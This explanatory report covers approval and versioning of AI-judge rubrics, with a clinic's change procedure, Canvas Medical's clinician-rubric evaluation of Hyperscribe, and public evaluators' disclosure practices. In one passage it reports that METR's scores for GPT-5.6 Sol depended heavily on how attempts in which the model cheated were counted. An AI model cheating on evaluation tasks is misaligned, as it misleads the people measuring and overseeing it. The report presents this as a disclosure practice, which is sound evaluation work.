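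Requiring approval for each edit to a judge's criteria means that someone can explain the decision and has a reason to think about it beforehand. This benefit doesn't depend on how many bad edits the approver stops. For example, a reworded check might cause the judge to pass a dangerous reply, and the patient's family might ask who decided that such a reply was acceptable. If nobody had approved the edit, the developer could say that he only fixed the wording, and the physicians could say that nobody asked them.

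A lead physician can fairly be held responsible for a change to an AI judge's criteria only if she had time to read it, saw how it affected verdicts on real replies, and could reject it without having to justify a delayed release. If she gets a list of 30 edits on a Friday afternoon, with no changed verdicts to look at and a release planned for Monday, her signature mainly shifts the blame from the developers to her. The developers may even take less care because someone else will sign.

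The same test applies when software writes the judge's instructions from labels. The physicians who corrected 50 verdicts can answer for those verdicts, but unless one of them has also accepted the new instructions, whoever registered the judge is answerable for it. At most clinics, that would be a developer.

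## Rules for changing rubrics in practice

The clinic can avoid sending its lead physician a list of 30 edits on a Friday if it sends her only the edits that need a physician and decides beforehand what evidence to include with each. It can build a procedure for this from practices that each have some evidence or argument behind them. Nobody has tested the combination, and its time limits are suggestions.

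### Four classes of change

Two questions sort most edits. Would the physicians now label any old reply differently, and would the judge give any reply a different verdict?

If the answer to both is no, the change is editorial. Correcting "does" to "dose" in the second check is editorial if the verdicts change no more than the judge's ordinary noise would explain. A clarifying change keeps the labels the same but brings some verdicts closer to them. For instance, rewording the fourth check as "states nothing about the patient that isn't in her record" should stop the judge from reading it too literally. A change is substantive if the physicians want something different from before, so that some old labels are now wrong. An emergency change is one that can't wait for the evidence.

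| | Editorial | Clarifying | Substantive | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A second developer | The lead physician | The lead physician, once two physicians have relabelled the affected replies | Any physician on duty |
| Evidence | Repeated gradings of the anchor set with both wordings | The same, plus the changed verdicts on a recent sample | The same, plus the new labels and the pass rate under both rubrics | The reply that raised the alarm |
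| Who hears of it | Anyone who reads the notes beside the scores | The medical director, the same day | The director and the developers, in advance | All of them, at once |
| When it takes effect | On acceptance | The next working day | On an announced date | Immediately, for seven days at most |
| How to reverse it | Reload the old version | Reload it and regrade the replies scored since | The same, and decide whether the new labels stand | It lapses unless the lead physician accepts it under another class |

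Whoever makes an edit shouldn't choose its class alone. The developer who weakened the third check to "at least one warning sign" might have called that a clarification, but comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels would have revealed the change, because the judge would have started to pass replies that the physicians had marked as flawed. This comparison can miss other changes. Replacing "names the warning signs" with "says when to seek care" looks editorial if the anchor set has no flawed replies that say when to seek care without naming the warning signs. It is therefore safer to limit the editorial class to spelling, punctuation and layout, and to send every change of wording to the physician.

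The same two questions apply to a new judge model, threshold or aggregation rule. Such a change alters the verdicts but not the physicians' labels, so it counts as "clarifying".

Clarifying changes are harder to distinguish from substantive ones, because a physician who has read several hundred replies can't always tell whether she has found better words for her standard or changed it. She can check against the labels on old replies, and if she would now label one differently, her standard has changed.

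Few emergencies call for an edit to the rubric. When the assistant gives dangerous advice, a stricter judge can fail the reply only after it has been written, and the patient may already have read it. The clinic should first change the assistant or send such questions to a nurse. An emergency edit makes sense if the judge selects replies for human review, or if a release test is due that day. The edit should only make the judge stricter, because a judge that is too strict wastes some staff time, while one that is too lenient hides bad replies.

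The clinic can also try a clarifying or substantive change in "shadow mode", where the new rubric grades live replies but nobody acts on its verdicts. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the thresholds of a rule-based safety layer that has not yet been used in live care. A clinician would have to review an adjusted threshold before it took effect again.

### One change from request to reversal

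For example, a patient on warfarin fell and bled into the brain, and the physicians now want replies to patients on blood thinners to include a warning about head injuries. On Monday, a general practitioner files a request and attaches the reply the patient had received. A developer changes the assistant's instructions the same day, then drafts a fifth check for the judge: "If the patient takes a blood thinner, does the reply say that a blow to the head needs urgent care?" The change is substantive because until now the physicians accepted replies without this warning.

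On Wednesday, two physicians separately relabel the affected anchors without seeing the draft. The set contains 100 replies, half of them labeled good. Eighteen went to patients on blood thinners, and 11 of those are labeled good. The physicians agree that six of the 11 are now flawed. Of the other five, two already mention head injuries and three only confirm appointments, where a warning about bleeding would be out of place. The set now has 44 good replies and 56 flawed ones, so it needs its own new version number. Otherwise, the share of flawed replies caught would seem to drop in the change history, although only the labels had changed.

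On Friday, the developer tests the draft. It correctly fails the six newly flawed replies, but it also fails the three about appointments, which should pass. He limits the check to replies that give medical advice, and the second draft judges all 11 replies correctly. The entry records that he tried two drafts.

The judge then grades last month's sample of 200 replies, which the developer hasn't used for drafting, once with the old rubric and once with the new one. Ten replies switch from pass to fail and none switch the other way, so the pass rate falls from 84% to 79%. The following Tuesday, the lead physician reads those ten replies. She also reads ten replies to patients on blood thinners whose verdicts stayed the same, because a flawed reply that both versions pass wouldn't be among the changed verdicts. She agrees with nine of the ten new failures but would have passed the tenth, which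 answers a question about cough syrup. If she asked for a third draft to fix this, the 200 replies would no longer be an independent test of that draft, so she accepts the check and records the exception.

She tells the medical director that the pass rate will be about five points lower from Thursday for a reason unrelated to the assistant. She also tells the developers, because one of them uses the same rubric file to compute a training reward. He pins the training run to the old version until he has tested the new one in training. The clinic can switch mid-month and still keep its monthly figures consistent, because it already knows last month's pass rate under both rubrics and can regrade the first part of this month.

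The approval also includes a rule for going back to the old rubric. The lead physician will read the next ten replies that fail only the new check, and if more than three of them are good, the clinic will restore the old rubric. This will happen about 1% of the time if one in ten of the check's failures is wrong, and about 83% of the time if half of them are.

Going back to the previous rubric means reloading it and regrading everything scored since Thursday. The new labels stay because the physicians still want head injuries mentioned, so the old rubric will agree with them less than it did with the old labels. The clinic would also have to review any release of the assistant it approved based on the withdrawn scores.

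All this takes ten days. In the sample, nine of 200 replies were flawed under the new definition but passed under the old rubric. At that rate, with 1,000 replies a month, the judge would wrongly pass about 15 replies in ten days if nobody had fixed the assistant on the first day.

The physicians' time is the larger cost. If relabelling takes two minutes a reply, the two physicians together spend 72 minutes on the 18 anchors. With another 30 minutes for settling disagreements, an hour for the lead physician's 20 replies at three minutes each, and half an hour for the ten she reads later, the total is a little over three hours. Treating 50 edits a year this way would take about 160 hours. If 30 of the 50 are editorial, 15 are clarifying and need 40 minutes each, and five are substantive, the total drops to about 26 hours. This saving depends on classifying the edits correctly, so the lead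 physician should read a few of the editorial changes every quarter to check whether any belonged in another class.

### A medical scribe tested against clinicians' rubrics

Canvas Medical, which provides electronic health records to medical practices, has published an unusually complete account of how it uses clinicians' rubrics. Its program Hyperscribe listens to a consultation and drafts updates to the patient's record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests each new version before deployment. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on the scoring method and its results.

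Unlike the clinic's four checks, which apply to every reply, each of these rubrics applies to one consultation. A clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes that different versions of Hyperscribe had written, and picked the best and the worst. She then wrote criteria for a good note and gave each a weight for its clinical importance. A second clinician did the same independently. A language model scores a note by judging how far it satisfies each criterion, from 0 to 1, and taking the weighted average:

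S = 100 × (w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, s_i is how far the note satisfies it, and k is the number of criteria, typically five.

To find out whether a rubric expressed its author's judgment, the researchers had the model score the notes she had judged best and worst, three times each. They accepted the rubric only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst. Twenty clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed. The researchers used 1,646, two for each of 823 consultations.

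Nearly half of the rubrics fail this test, but it is weaker than that suggests because it uses only two notes. The three repetitions add little, since the model gives almost the same score every time (the median difference between repeated scores under the clinicians' rubrics was zero). A rubric unrelated to the quality of the notes could therefore put the best one first up to half of the time. Clinicians also felt some pressure to produce a gap, and one described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9% among the accepted rubrics, but the researchers had selected these rubrics for having a gap between those same two notes.

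The two clinicians' rubrics for a consultation often ranked notes differently. Their agreement in the later experiments, measured by Kendall's tau, was between 0.38 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. At 0.4, two rubrics put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, if there are no ties. OpenAI's model o3 also wrote rubrics, which didn't have to pass the acceptance test. These agreed with the clinicians' rubrics slightly better, at 0.42 to 0.46. In the first four experiments, the clinicians' rubrics had agreed more with one another than with o3's. Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to better model-written rubrics and partly to better notes, whose scores bunched so close to the top that there was little difference left to rank.

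This is consistent with the security experiment in which a model-written rubric failed nearly every correct report. A rubric that demands too much of every note can still rank the notes sensibly, and it causes problems only when someone needs a pass-or-fail verdict.

The rubrics let Canvas Medical test changes to Hyperscribe without asking the clinicians again. Each version generated ten notes for every consultation, and the same scoring model graded them all.

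| Version | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median hardly moved over three rounds of engineering, then jumped with the newer language models. The lower quartile, the score that a quarter of the notes fall below, dropped by about four points over the first two changes, which someone watching only the median would have missed. The paper gives no minimum score that a version had to reach and reports no version that the test kept out of use, so it shows that the company measured before deploying, but not that the results ever stopped a deployment.

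The company also collected 107 comments from users between September and December 2025. The share that reported errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, and the share with praise rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Some complaints were about problems no rubric could detect, such as users being unable to stop a paused recording. The median processing time was 8.1 seconds per stretch of audio, and 99.6% of attempts to write a note succeeded after retries. The comments came from early adopters, and there was no comparison group. Canvas Medical funded the work and employed or contracted several of the researchers, including the lead author.

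Writing the rubrics took 919 hours over five months. Shah and colleagues estimate 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50, for each rubric that passed, which implies a rate of $100 an hour and a total of roughly $92,000. The 919 hours come to about 33 minutes for each of the 1,646 rubrics they used. Testing a version cost about $3,600 in computing. At $100 an hour, the clinic's change to the fifth check would cost about $320 in physicians' time. Its 700 gradings would add perhaps $35, if each costs about five cents, as scoring did in the study.

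The test before deployment applies to changes in Hyperscribe, and the paper describes no procedure for changing a rubric after the researchers accepted it. They could reuse the acceptance test by having the model score the same best and worst notes with the revised rubric. This would work for clarifying changes, but after a substantive change, the clinician might no longer consider the same note the best. She would therefore have to choose the best and worst notes again before the test, much as the clinic's physicians had to relabel their anchors.

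### How public evaluators disclose scoring changes

Organisations that publish test results for others to compare have to warn readers of scoring changes in the results themselves, usually with a version number, because they can't contact them all.

Inspect Evals is an open-source collection of more than 200 tests for AI models. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, says in *inspect-evals 0.30.0* that it maintains the collection and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has contributed. Each test's version has a number and a letter, such as 2-B. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* policy requires a higher number whenever a change could make a model's results no longer comparable across versions. Such changes include those to scoring logic, prompts, templates and data, as well as bug fixes that affect results. The letter changes when the test's inputs change in a way that could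 break other people's programs. Each new version needs a changelog entry.

The number therefore reflects the effect of a change, not its size. The software package that contains the tests has a separate three-part version number, and Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats a fix to a scorer as a "patch", the smallest step in that number. Somebody who watched only the package version could mistake a change that breaks comparisons for routine maintenance. One of the policy's sample entries gives the test StrongREJECT version 2-B because of an ordinary-looking fix to how the software picks the judge model.

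Even a well-kept version number may not cover the whole judge configuration. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the collection's version of HealthBench uses GPT-4o-mini as the default judge, but users can choose another model with a command-line option. OpenAI's original uses GPT-4.1. So two people can run the same version of the test with different judges, and their scores are comparable only if both report which model they used.

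Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs showing it. This restricts who can propose a change, which is a different safeguard from having a named expert accept it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used another form of disclosure in June 2026. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half of the time. The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, and publishing all three shows readers how much the result depends on the scoring rule. If METR had published only one figure and later changed its rule on cheating, readers might have mistaken the change for an enormous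 gain or loss in ability.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, combines several tests into an index and numbers each version of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version and 53 on a later one. A reader who saw the two scores without the version numbers could conclude that the model had got worse. Version numbers prevent that mistake, but comparing models over time also requires scoring the older ones on the newer index, just as the clinic has to regrade March's replies with April's rubric.

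METR's choice was about a scoring rule, and Artificial Analysis's was about what to include in an index. Neither is necessarily a rubric for an AI judge, but the clinic could use both methods for its own rubric. Until the physicians settle a dispute over a check, the clinic's director could see the pass rate with and without that check.

### What official documents ask for

The most direct official guidance on rubrics for AI judges is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare models. It notes that a rubric may need refining after the first outputs come in, and advises evaluators to record what they changed at each step, why, and how the change affected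 results. They should also compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, keep the judge's logs, and label each version of an evaluation.

The network's advice covers how to document rubric changes but not who may approve them. It describes best practice for outside evaluators who run existing tests and leaves out how to build new ones, so a clinic that grades its own assistant would be using the advice for something it wasn't written for. The network's sample numbering scheme gives bug fixes the smallest step, as the Inspect Evals package does. But a bug fix in the grading can change a score a lot, so a team with an AI judge would do better to follow the Inspect Evals rule for single tests, which bases the version number on whether results are still comparable.

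The network builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), which covers how to choose tests, run them and report the results. The network refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on AI judges and versioning. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026.

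The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an obligation. According to the network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. The requirement covers evaluations as a whole, but one could infer from the word "reproducibility" that it extends to rubrics, since nobody can reproduce an AI judge's scores without the exact rubric and model.

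In medicine, the rules apply to the product rather than the judge that grades it. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on validating AI agents, the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how an AI-enabled device may change, but its guidance on managing such devices over their whole lifetime is still a non-binding draft. Mirto and colleagues conclude that regulators now expect traceability and change control for AI-enabled medical devices. If the clinic's assistant counted as such a device, changes to it could fall under these expectations. A change to the judge's third check would matter indirectly, because the judge's scores might be part of the evidence that the assistant is still safe.

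Two AI companies have also made statements about review, but neither statement specifies who has to approve a change to the rubrics that the company uses in evaluation or training. Anthropic's advice on pull requests is about new test tasks, and xAI's promise of review after the Grok incident is about a chatbot's instructions.
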